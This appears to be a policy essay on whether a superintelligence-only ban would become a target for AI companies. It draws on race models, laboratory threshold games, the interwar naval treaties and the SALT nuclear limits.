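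The firms do worse when they learn of each other's decisions late. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, since neither gains by stopping first. Distrust is worse, because every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a "crazy type" that never stops. Faster news can hurt at first, because each firm then loses little by racing until it sees its rival stop. An enforced legal limit would ease both problems, since neither firm would have to stop first or trust the other.

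In a second model, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let firms pause and resume. Safety, meaning things like alignment research and the readiness of institutions, improves at a steady speed *g*, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster can strike only while the frontier is ahead of safety. If a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α and its rival's lowers it at rate β, the outcome depends on how risky racing is overall:

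- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level with safety can't sustain a joint slowdown.
- Between that figure and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace still is.

In one example, where α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Secrecy makes cooperation harder in the middle range between them, because a firm that can hide its internal models until release can build a lead before its rival responds. If the delay is long enough, keeping pace is no longer an equilibrium.

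This result gives reason to hope that companies will restrain themselves, but the firms in the model always know exactly how far safety has progressed, whereas Krueger's main argument is that nobody knows this.

Other modellers disagree about whether shared danger restrains anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner gains a sizeable advantage and a disaster hits everybody, and the players race however large the disaster would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise rejects the view that racing is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Much depends on how bad it is to come second,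 because players who expect losing to be nearly as bad as a disaster have little reason to hold back for fear of one.

### An illustrative example with a legal limit

This example uses invented numbers and a different scale from the one used earlier for today's frontier. Capability runs from 0 to 100, and the danger point is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The law sets a limit of 60, and companies obey it.

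1. The leading company decides in advance how capable a system to build. It gains 1 for each unit of capability.
2. In a catastrophe it loses 50. The harm to everyone else may be far greater, but the company doesn't count it.
3. Each further unit raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs the company 0.5 on average. It comes out 0.5 ahead on every unit, so it goes to 60.
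4. A rival that catches up adds no risk, because only the most capable system matters. It goes to 60 too.

Both companies race to the edge of the ban, as the critics say, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. With no limit, both would go to 100 and catastrophe would be certain, so the ban lowers the chance by 40 percentage points.

| Version of the example | Where companies stop | Chance of catastrophe |
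|---|---|---|
| Limit of 60 | 60 | 60% |
| No limit | 100 | 100% |
| Limit of 20 | 20 | 20% |
| Limit of 60, and a company loses 150 if its own system passes the danger point | 0 | 0% |
| Limit of 60, and everyone knows that the danger point is 70 | 60 | 0% |
| Limit of 60, and companies advance one unit at a time | 50 | 50% |

Lowering the limit to 20 works because it forces companies to stop at a lower capability, even though their motives stay the same. It also gives up 40 units of capability and any medicine or science that would have come from them.

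**Liability.** Once the private loss exceeds 100, each unit costs a company more than the 1 it brings in, so companies stay at 0. This happens only because the example makes every unit equally valuable. If early units were worth more than later ones, companies might stop partway up.

The loss has to depend on the company's own system. Suppose every company loses 150 in any catastrophe, whoever causes it. A company that expects its rival to go to 60 can't reduce the risk by holding back, so it goes to 60 as well. Both staying at 0 is also an equilibrium, but neither company can bring it about alone. Race models differ on how the loss is shared. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, a disaster affects all competitors equally, while in *To regulate or not* (2019) the risk falls only on players who ignore safety procedures. Liability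 could move companies towards the second case, provided they own enough to pay.

**A known danger point.** If everyone knew that the danger point was 70, a limit of 60 would remove the risk. Even without the law, a company with no rivals would stop just short of 70, because nearly 70 units in safety are worth more to it than 100 units minus a certain loss of 50. With two companies, there is a worse equilibrium in which each expects the other to go to 100 and sees no point in stopping. This is Barrett's coordination problem, and any enforced limit below 70 would solve it.

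If a company advances in small steps and has reached 50 safely, it knows that the danger point is in the remaining 50 units. The next unit has a one-in-fifty chance of setting off a catastrophe. The company's expected loss from that unit is 1, which cancels the gain, so it stops there, ten units short of the legal limit, and the law makes no difference. If its private loss from a catastrophe were 40 or less, it would continue to the limit of 60. Real AI development lies somewhere between this version and the original, depending on how much capability each training run adds.

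### What makes the limit a destination

In general, a company keeps going as long as its gain from the next unit exceeds the chance that the unit causes a catastrophe, multiplied by what the company itself would lose. If this holds for every unit up to the legal limit, the company will go all the way to the limit.

The percentages also assume that somebody can measure capability exactly, so there is no overshoot, and that the danger point is certainly on the scale. If there might be no danger point, the chance of catastrophe would be lower, but companies would have even less reason to stop before the limit.

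Another assumption is that a company is safe once it stops. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where the systems already built remain dangerous. Stopping then avoids only the additional risk from going further. If the existing danger is severe but no longer growing, it gives firms no reason to stop, because they face it either way.

The gain from capability may also flatten before the limit. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers the cost of making a product, but each further saving matters less. With their numbers and a constant risk, firms stop voluntarily once unit costs have fallen by 40 to 44%. They stop sooner in a larger market, where their margins are already comfortable. If AI worked like this, companies might never come near the limit. General-purpose models may be different, because a model already good enough for translation can still earn more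 by becoming good enough for drug chemistry. For companies to stop before the limit, the gain would have to flatten across most of a model's possible uses.

Fear of prosecution could also keep companies away from the limit. Suppose the regulator's test can read up to 10 units too high or too low, with every error in that range equally likely, and a company that fails it loses 30. Each unit past 50 then adds a one-in-twenty chance of failing. That is an expected loss of 1.5, against a net gain of 0.5, so companies stop at 50. A dash to 100 would also leave a company worse off. Companies still race, but they stop ten units lower, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 60% to 50%. Under ControlAI's draft, with its vague threshold and life sentences, they might stay much further from the limit, though a model can't show whether real companies would.

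Buyers may prefer cautious suppliers too. Armstrong and colleagues find that risk falls when a team gains little by skimping on safety, and customers who paid for reliability would have roughly that effect. In the example, the leader would stay at 0 if buyers' preference for caution cut its gain to less than 0.5 a unit. But customers mostly choose a careful supplier to protect themselves from bad advice or leaked data. A catastrophe would hit them whichever supplier they had chosen, so they have much less reason to pay extra to prevent one.

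## Laboratory games with a hidden threshold

Laboratory games put real people, with real money to lose, in a position similar to that of the calculating players in economic models. Researchers designed most of these games with climate change in mind. Players pay into a common account, and if the total falls short of a threshold, they lose most of their remaining money in a disaster. Paying in corresponds to a company holding back, so a higher threshold means the group needs more restraint to stay safe.

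### When players know the threshold

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the basic game. Six players get €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reaches €120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it doesn't, they have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it, depending on the version.

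With a 90% risk of loss, each player goes home with €20 if everyone pays €2 a round and the group reaches €120, compared with an average of €4 if nobody pays. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reran this version as its baseline and found that only about half the groups reached the target. These groups knew exactly where the threshold was, so knowing it isn't always enough for a group to reach it.

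Letting players talk seems to help a lot. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011) let players propose a group target before the first and sixth rounds, and took 90% of the remaining money from any group that missed the threshold. All ten groups that knew the threshold reached it, and seven of them paid exactly €120.

### When the threshold is hidden

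Dannenberg and colleagues also ran versions in which the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240, in steps of €20. They drew a ball to set the threshold only after the last round. When players knew the odds of each value, two groups in ten paid at least €120. In two other versions, neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds. A student who didn't know the purpose of the task had set the odds for one of these by spreading 50 balls over a blank grid. No group in that version reached €120, and one group in ten did in the other. These two versions are the closest to AI, because nobody has reliable odds for the danger point either.

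€120 is a harsh standard, though. Reaching €240 would have guaranteed safety but left the players with nothing to save. When all 13 possible thresholds were equally likely, a group would have maximised its expected earnings by paying €100, for a 46% chance of avoiding the loss. The groups averaged about €101, roughly the amount they should have paid. The evidence here that uncertainty ruins cooperation is therefore weaker than the count of successful groups suggests.

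Groups varied widely around these averages. When a student had set the odds, one group paid in €6 in the first round and a total of €26 by the end, while another went from €14 to €118. Groups that started well and shared the cost evenly tended to keep paying.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* reports an experiment in which uncertainty did more harm. In groups of ten, 400 students played once for money. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and received €0.05 for every chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each player lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

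With the threshold fixed at 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided disaster. In each of the two that failed, one player had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the loss could be anything from €10 to €20 but the threshold was still 150, all ten groups avoided disaster. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine of the ten groups were certain to fail and the other had a 7% chance of avoiding disaster. When both the loss and the threshold were hidden, seven groups had no chance and three had a chance of between 9% and 20%.

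These groups weren't being sensibly cautious, as Dannenberg's were. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each player would have been sure of €10. If everyone had bought only the ten cheap ones, each would have ended up with nothing. (Both figures leave out a fixed €20 that the experimenters gave each player to cover losses.)

### How narrow the range has to be

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added three narrower ranges to two of those versions, for 500 students in all. Barrett's theory predicts a sharp break between ranges, and the arithmetic for one expensive chip shows where it should come:

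1. If the threshold lies in a range 100 chips wide, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays. The chip costs €1, so a selfish player doesn't buy it.
2. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth 80 cents, which is still too little.
3. If the range is 10 chips wide, it is worth €1.55, so the player buys it, provided the others are buying enough to bring the total into the range.

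The break should come at a width of 15.8 chips.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Average chips bought by a group | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the rest had a 30% to 80% chance | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one had a 7% chance | 77 | 18% |

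Cooperation broke down at the level of uncertainty the theory predicted. When the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, the best group bought 139 chips, so no group reached even the bottom of the range. Players were less selfish than the theory assumes, since a purely selfish group would have bought nothing. When players in the uncertain versions were asked to guess the threshold, their answers averaged very close to 150, so they hadn't misjudged it.

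The exact width of 15.8 doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on the prices in the game. But the general pattern might apply, in that a slightly better estimate of the danger point could change nothing, while a much better one could change a great deal.

### Warnings, promises and punishment

In real life, people might learn where the danger is as they get closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people at an Australian university, who played the ten-round game in groups of six, with dollars in place of euros. Some groups knew at first only that the threshold was between $0 and $240, then got an unexpected warning before the sixth round that narrowed the range.

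Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% for groups that never got a warning. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 didn't help (38%), but one that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance to 61%. Average payments rose clearly, from $101 to $124, but with only ten groups in each version, the improvement in the chance of avoiding disaster could have been luck.

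The 42% looks much better than the near-certain failure in Barrett and Dannenberg's widest range. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that uncertainty does less harm when people play repeatedly, though they warn that the studies differ in other ways. One such difference, the lowest possible threshold, may explain much of the gap. When the threshold can be as low as zero, every dollar raises the chance of reaching it, so a group that contributes 42% of the maximum has a 42% chance. But when the range is 100 to 200 chips, a group that contributes 42% of the maximum has no chance.

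Talking helps less when the threshold is hidden, because players start to bluff. When the range of possible thresholds was widest in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players pledged about 16 chips each and bought about 8. Two-thirds of them said afterwards that they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. A company that promises to slow down if its rivals do might have the same motive.

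When the threshold is known, pledges can help a group recover from a bad start. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software made three players pay the maximum for three rounds while three others paid nothing. Without communication, the players who had paid nothing, and so were richer, went on paying much less than the others. When players could make pledges, the richer ones promised to catch up, and groups avoided disaster far more often. Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a compulsory target halfway through the game modestly raised the chance of reaching the final one.

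In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about how players felt and what they expected helped cooperative players keep investing when the group fell behind, but had no effect on committed free riders.

Punishment might change how those players behave. Irwin concludes in the 2008 review *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas* that people cooperate more when they can punish defectors without having to stop cooperating themselves. But that research covers social dilemmas in general, and the threshold games described here gave players no way to punish each other. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude from their own results that countries should use penalties such as trade restrictions, because fear of an uncertain threshold won't restrain them.

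### Taking from a pool of unknown size

In another family of games, players take instead of giving, which looks more like companies using up headroom. In *Resource dilemmas with environmental uncertainty and asymmetric players*, Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman had groups of players privately request points from a common pool in 30 separate trials. If the requests totaled no more than the pool, everyone got what they had asked for, and otherwise nobody got anything.

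In this 1990 experiment, players in groups of five requested points from a pool that held exactly 500, between 250 and 750, or between 0 and 1,000. The pool always averaged 500, but players asked for more as the range widened. According to a research summary on Grantome, a grant database, this made them more likely to get nothing.

Self-interest alone can produce this pattern. With a known pool of 500, an equal share is 100 points. If the pool could be anywhere from 250 to 750 and each player wants the most points on average, the equilibrium request is 125 per player, and the group gets its points only a quarter of the time. For a pool of 0 to 1,000, the request rises to 167 and the chance of getting the points falls to one in six. A wider range makes a large pool possible, and a player who asks for more bears only part of the group's loss if the total exceeds the pool.

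The same researchers later tested ranges as narrow as 495 to 505. Two experiments in *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* supported the main qualitative predictions of their equilibrium model. Barrett and Dannenberg note in their survey of this literature that requests rose only when the range became very wide. They also report the psychological explanation that people overestimate the size of an uncertain pool and expect others to ask for more.

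Players don't necessarily become more careful when a pool has to last. Botelho, Pinto and colleagues let people draw on a pool over several periods, and many took so much at the start that the game ended immediately. The pool lasted longer when there was less uncertainty.

Requests in these games add up, so one player's restraint leaves more for the others. That wouldn't be true of AI if, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the danger depends on the most capable system.

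### From students to companies

The players were mostly students playing for small sums. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, they took home €13 on average. The small stakes may matter less than they seem to, since the break in Barrett and Dannenberg's results depends on the size of the loss relative to the cost of preventing it. But unlike these players, a company's directors answer to investors and take legal advice.

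Larger losses could even reverse the effect of uncertainty. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an experiment by McBride in which uncertainty could raise contributions when success was worth enough to the players. They also cite one by Suleiman and colleagues in which uncertainty helped when the average threshold was high. But Barrett and Dannenberg, in their survey, say the same experiment showed that it helped when the average was low, so it is unclear what that experiment found. Still, a company that expected a disaster to ruin it might be more careful if it didn't know where the danger point was.

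Other differences probably make the laboratory results too optimistic. Every player knew there was a threshold, and most knew the range it lay in, but AI companies disagree about whether a danger point exists. The players were also equals, while a company that is behind has more reason to keep going.

In the one-off games, players could not gradually build the trust or reputation that might restrain a handful of companies watching one another for years. Players could also break a pledge without penalty, so the results offer some evidence about voluntary restraint but little about a ban enforced with inspectors and prison sentences.

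### Adding a legal limit to the game

None of these experiments included a law that set a limit on the safe side of the hidden threshold, but it's fairly easy to work out what one might do. Suppose that, in the game with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips, a law guarantees that every player pays a €15 penalty if the group buys fewer than a stated number. Chips represent restraint, so a stricter law requires more of them. Suppose also that groups buy exactly the required number, as groups with a known threshold roughly did.

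- If the law requires 100 chips, every group obeys it and disaster still follows, because the hidden threshold is above 100. Each player ends up with nothing.
- If it requires 150, the group escapes half the time, and players get €5 each on average.
- If it requires 200, the group is always safe and each player gets €10.

All three laws are equally clear and well enforced. A requirement of 150 chips is much better than no law, but only because the hidden threshold might be 150 or lower. If it is 160, the group stops at the required 150 and loses the money anyway. Similarly, a legal limit on AI, however certain, prevents catastrophe only if it is below the danger point. If AI becomes dangerous only at superintelligence, a ban that starts there would work like the 200-chip law. If every plausible danger point comes earlier, and companies go all the way to the limit, the ban would work like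 the 100-chip law.

Companies could in principle add their own safety margin, but the players rarely did. After the narrower warning in the experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, a group could make itself completely safe by paying $132, or $22 per player. An equal share of the expected threshold was $20 per player, and only two groups in ten paid the extra $2 per player.

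## Naval limits between the world wars

In 1922 the main naval powers signed a treaty under which no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons. Most cruisers at the time were much smaller, but within a few years all the leading navies were building ships of about that size. The treaty's far stricter limit on battleships stopped nearly all construction of them for more than a decade. Because the same countries accepted both a loose limit and a strict one, the treaty is an unusually good historical test of whether a maximum becomes a target.

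### The 1922 treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were all planning large numbers of capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers, the most powerful warships of the day. On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, gives the details. The United States alone would scrap 30 ships, half of them still under construction, with a total displacement of 846,000 tons. (A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight.)

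Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty close to this plan in February 1922. Its text, in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), lists every capital ship each country could keep.

| Country | Capital ships kept | Ships to scrap or cancel under Hughes's plan | Ceiling on replacement tonnage |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 30 | 525,000 |
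| British Empire | 22 | 23 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 25 | 315,000 |

France and Italy each got a ceiling of 175,000 tons. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a new capital ship for ten years, and no new one could displace more than 35,000 tons.

Cruisers were smaller, faster ships that scouted for the battle fleet and either protected merchant shipping or attacked it. The treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build. Hall explains that Britain and France thought their empires and trade routes required a certain number of smaller warships, whatever other countries had. After the war, most navies also had more of these ships than they could easily man, so the negotiators saw little risk in leaving their numbers unlimited.

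The treaty defined any new warship above 10,000 tons, other than an aircraft carrier, as a capital ship. A navy that wanted a 12,000-ton cruiser in 1925 would have had to count it as a capital ship and wait years to start building it, while a 10,000-ton cruiser did not count toward any limit on total tonnage.

### How 10,000 tons became the standard

According to Hall, the British Empire had 63 cruisers built or under construction in 1926, with a total displacement of 380,670 tons. They averaged about 6,000 tons each, even with some of the new, larger ships included. The 40 American cruisers averaged about 8,400 tons. The treaty had therefore left both navies plenty of room to build larger cruisers.

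Navies quickly began building cruisers up to the treaty limits. A newspaper report of September 1925, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, warned of a new arms race with cruisers in place of battleships. All the leading powers were trying to get as much speed and striking power as possible into a ship of 10,000 tons, and Britain was already building five of its Kent class at about £3 million each. Ships built to these limits came to be called treaty cruisers, and Britain had commissioned 13 of them by 1930, according to a review on publisher Pen & Sword's website. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931), a critical article from the time, put the world total at about 70.

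Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at the battle of Jutland, said the limit had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete "at one stroke". Papers Past's *New Cruisers*, a 1927 report of his remarks, also quotes the naval journalist Archibald Hurd, who pointed out that there were far fewer cruisers afloat than before the war, when Britain had 110, with 17 more under construction. Navies were therefore competing more over the size and power of their cruisers than over the number.

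According to the 1931 article, the United States felt it had to have treaty cruisers because they were the most powerful ships allowed in their class and because other countries had them. A cruiser with 8-inch guns could outrange one with 6-inch guns, so a navy that kept to smaller ships risked losing them on the trade routes. The new type was probably not worth the money, according to the article, because it was too slow to catch the fastest light cruisers and too weak to survive a battle between main fleets.

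Designers could not fit everything they wanted into 10,000 tons. The engines needed for speed, the guns and the armour were all heavy, so more of one meant less of the others. France's first two treaty cruisers, *Duquesne* and *Tourville*, were "virtually unprotected", according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The later *Suffren* had a narrow belt of armour 50 millimetres thick. A cap on training compute could similarly tempt a company to cut safety training if that training used operations the company would rather use to make its model more capable.

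### Ships over the limit

The treaty counted a ship's "standard" displacement, which included the crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. The American *Pensacola*, one of the first treaty cruisers, was well within the limit with a standard displacement of about 9,100 tons, but it weighed about 11,500 tons fully loaded.

Other ships exceeded the limit even by this generous measure. Italy declared its four Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, but each displaced more than 11,000. Padre Steve (2009), in *The Treaty Cruisers*, claims that Japan built only one class of cruiser that complied. The source is a personal blog, so the claim needs some caution, but historians generally accept that several Japanese cruisers were overweight.

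Rival governments had no good way to check a cruiser's displacement, although a naval attaché could count its guns from the quayside. The 1922 treaty required countries to tell one another the displacement and main dimensions of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but not of cruisers for their own fleets, and it provided for no inspections.

Some of the excess may have been accidental. Designers had to estimate a ship's weight before it was built, and a navy that aimed for exactly 10,000 tons could easily miss. *Pensacola* ended up about 900 tons under. A navy whose ship ended up 900 tons over by mistake would have had an awkward choice between admitting a breach and keeping quiet. AI companies would also risk overshooting a limit by mistake, and they would be less able to predict the result.

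### London and the Vinson–Trammell Act

The powers met at Geneva in 1927 to try to close the gap in the treaty, but Britain and the United States could not agree on how many cruisers each should have. A new treaty, agreed in London in April 1930, allowed the United States 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and capped the total tonnage of cruisers with smaller guns. France and Italy did not accept these limits, but NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records that all five powers agreed to start no replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. This extended the battleship holiday by about five years.

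A cap on the number of ships stops countries from racing to build more of them, but a country allowed only 18 has every reason to make each one as powerful as the rules permit. The ceiling on total tonnage gave navies a reason to build smaller light cruisers, because larger ones meant fewer ships. But it did not stop them from looking for ways around the 8-inch limit. The 1931 article suggested a large cruiser with nine to twelve 6-inch guns. Each gun would fire two or three times as fast as an 8-inch gun, so at close range such a ship could beat a treaty cruiser. Japan and the United States later built big light cruisers with fifteen guns of about 6 inches.

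A limit evidently does not become a target when nobody wants to spend the money to reach it. For years the United States did not build up to its treaty limits. It had almost no aircraft carriers in the early 1920s, although the treaty allowed it 135,000 tons of them. American naval planners found it easier to adjust to the treaties than to Congress's reluctance to pay for ships.

Congress changed its mind in March 1934 and passed the Vinson–Trammell Act, which authorised the navy to build up to the full strength allowed by the Washington and London treaties and to replace ships as they aged. Japan's seizure of Manchuria and the shortage of shipyard work during the Depression had given Congress reasons to want a bigger navy, and the treaty limits provided a target for its size. Supporters could present a very large building programme as merely catching up with what the country had agreed to.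 The Act did not fund the ships, so Congress still had to vote for the money later.

AI companies may need less encouragement to build up to a limit than the American navy did. The navy depended for funding on Congress, which saw warships as an expense, whereas a company can hope to sell a more capable model.

### Did the treaty cause the cruiser race?

Naval writers disagree about this. The 1931 article blames the negotiators, saying they had no idea that their limit would force a new type of ship on every navy and raise spending "all along the line". The reference page *Treaty Cruiser* says the US Navy had already spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with 8-inch guns, and had concluded that nothing smaller was worth building, given the distances in the Pacific. On this account, the limit suited at least one navy's existing plans, though the page agrees that it became a minimum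 as well as a maximum.

In his chapter of *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994), a collection of essays by historians, Maurer discusses the analyst Bruce Berkowitz, who compares the treaty to price controls, which can hold down prices for a while but do not remove the causes of inflation. Berkowitz argues that the treaty likewise left the powers' reasons for competing in place, so they competed in the ships it did not restrict. Maurer sees considerable merit in the idea that the race shifted to other ships, but he also thinks the treaty encouraged the building of large cruisers.

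The rivalry was older than the treaty, but Britain's behaviour suggests that the limit had some effect of its own. According to the 1931 article, Britain had enough bases around the world to use 6,500-ton cruisers efficiently. It still built far larger ones, and the Pen & Sword review says it was the first country to build treaty cruisers in significant numbers, so it was not simply copying ships its rivals had already finished. Each navy could infer from the limit what the others would probably build, and the safest response was to build the same.

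The limit also restrained cruiser design. If French designers left off armour to stay within 10,000 tons, they would presumably have preferred a bigger ship, so the race might have gone further without a treaty.

Who is right matters only up to a point for a superintelligence-only ban. If companies already intend to build the most capable systems they can, they will build up to the limit whether or not the ban encourages them. The ban would then be no worse than no law, and it might stop them sooner. If the limit itself leads companies to build more capable systems than they otherwise would, by making a certain level of capability the accepted standard, a badly placed ban could do some harm.

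### What the battleship limit achieved

The record on capital ships is much better. The powers scrapped existing ships and cancelled others that were partly built. In 1982, Hall called the treaty the only arms limitation agreement that had ever greatly reduced deployed weapons. Maurer concludes that the Washington and London treaties prevented a new generation of giant battleships for 15 years, and that the cruiser race cost much less than the battleship race would have.

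Some of the competition moved into cruisers, but a lot of it apparently disappeared. According to Maurer, Britain expected to build at least eight new capital ships if the conference failed, and the Admiralty had designed battle cruisers of 48,000 tons. Eight ships of that size would have totaled 384,000 tons. The 15 treaty cruisers Britain had under the London treaty totaled at most 150,000 tons.

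Berkowitz doubts that the treaty deserves the credit, because voters and finance ministries would not have paid for the battleships anyway. Maurer replies that two earlier attempts at a deal had failed and that Britain had reluctantly decided to compete. Hall's account supports part of each argument. Western governments badly wanted to cut spending in 1921, and the US Navy took 13% of the federal budget, but he thinks an agreement also required unusual political circumstances. A limit that saves governments money probably has a better chance of lasting than one that costs companies revenue.

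Even the strict limit had exceptions. Japan hurried to complete the battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted it to scrap, and insisted on keeping it. In return, the treaty let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. Companies might similarly rush to complete training runs before a pause took effect.

The treaty also let countries modernise their old battleships by adding up to 3,000 tons to each for protection against aircraft and submarines. The United States and Japan used this to make their battleships substantially better at fighting, and Britain complained that the Americans were breaking the rules. A compute limit that applied only to new training runs would similarly let companies keep improving existing models.

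The treaty also left room to build aircraft carriers. According to an official U.S. Navy history, most of the battleship allowance was already used, while most of the carrier allowance was not. Each country could convert two capital-ship hulls into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The political scientist Hedley Bull, cited in Goldstein and Maurer's book, argued that the limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines. He warned that a treaty covering only long-range nuclear weapons might have a similar effect.

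The system ended after Japan gave notice that it would leave, and the limits on capital ships lapsed at the end of 1936. In their introduction, Goldstein and Maurer blame the treaties for helping to delay British and American rearmament. According to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), the naval historian John Jordan judges the 1922 treaty by its limited aims and views it more favorably.

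### What a superintelligence ban would share

The most important difference between the two naval limits was where they were set relative to what navies had already built or begun. The battleship holiday stopped work on ships that countries were already building. The cruiser limit was higher than nearly every cruiser afloat, so navies could obey it while building bigger cruisers than before. A superintelligence-only ban resembles the cruiser limit, whereas the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose resembles the battleship holiday because its ceiling is below the level companies have already reached.

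The comparison isn't perfectly clean. Battleships also cost far more than cruisers, so governments had a stronger reason to give them up.

The treaty also left much uncontrolled, and this shaped the outcome. Hall thinks its eventual breakdown showed how vulnerable a system was if it did not cover every type of weapon and every region. A ban that applied only to a superintelligent system would not limit the number of slightly weaker systems, or the chips and research that lead towards a stronger one. Legislators could add such limits later, as the naval powers did in London, but that took the powers eight years and a failed conference, and AI companies could get much closer to the banned level in that time.

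Verification would probably be harder for AI. The naval powers had an exact definition of displacement, and shipyards could calculate it, yet some countries still broke the limit without admitting it. There is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to superintelligence. The 2025 Statement does not provide for inspections, but a statute could add them. A ban with proper inspections would be better enforced than the cruiser limit was, but it would still let companies develop AI right up to the threshold, as the cruiser limit let navies build up to the maximum displacement.

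A cruiser race also had no point at which building a slightly bigger ship risked a sudden catastrophe for everybody. A ship of 10,000 tons was a little more powerful than one of 9,000, and navies that built right up to their limit mostly wasted money. If AI has such a point below superintelligence, companies that built right up to the limit would pass it while still obeying the law.

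## Limits on nuclear launchers and test yields

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to two kinds of nuclear limits. The first capped the number of launchers each country could have for long-range missiles, but let both put more warheads on each missile. The second banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. The test limit is the closest historical parallel to a ban on superintelligence alone, because it prohibited only the most powerful tests and left smaller ones legal.

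### Launchers and warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced the Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the SALT I package. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the agreement froze silos for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. Each country could also add submarine launch tubes if it scrapped older launchers. The American total could rise from 656 to 710 and the Soviet total from 740 to 950.

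The agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, projected that MIRVs would increase the main American ICBM force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100 without any new launchers. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) used a Soviet official's papers to reconstruct the Soviet ICBM force year by year.

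| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| American ICBMs before MIRVs | 1,054 | about 1,100 |
| American ICBMs, mid-1970s | 1,054 | about 2,200 |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1972 | 1,293 | about 1,300 |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1977 | 1,416 | about 3,800 |
| Soviet ICBMs, 1984 | 1,398 | about 6,450 |

The Soviet warhead totals are the number of missiles of each type times the warheads each carried, excluding some older missiles. Submarines added many more warheads. In June 1972 Alexander Haig, a White House official, wrote that the permitted American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads in all, against 3,700 for the Soviets. But he was defending the agreement, and his American figure presumably counted MIRVs that the navy and air force had yet to install.

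Putting more warheads on each missile also changed the incentives in a crisis. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would use all its missiles to destroy half of the other side's. With ten per missile, 200 missiles could hit all 1,000 silos, so an attacker might gain by striking first.

American officials had foreseen this. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) takes its title from a warning that Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, gave in 1969. Smith wanted to ban MIRVs, but President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger opposed a ban because they thought the United States was ahead. In 1970 their negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs but not on producing them, with inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The Soviet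 Union, which had not yet tested any MIRVs, proposed a ban on production and deployment but not on testing.

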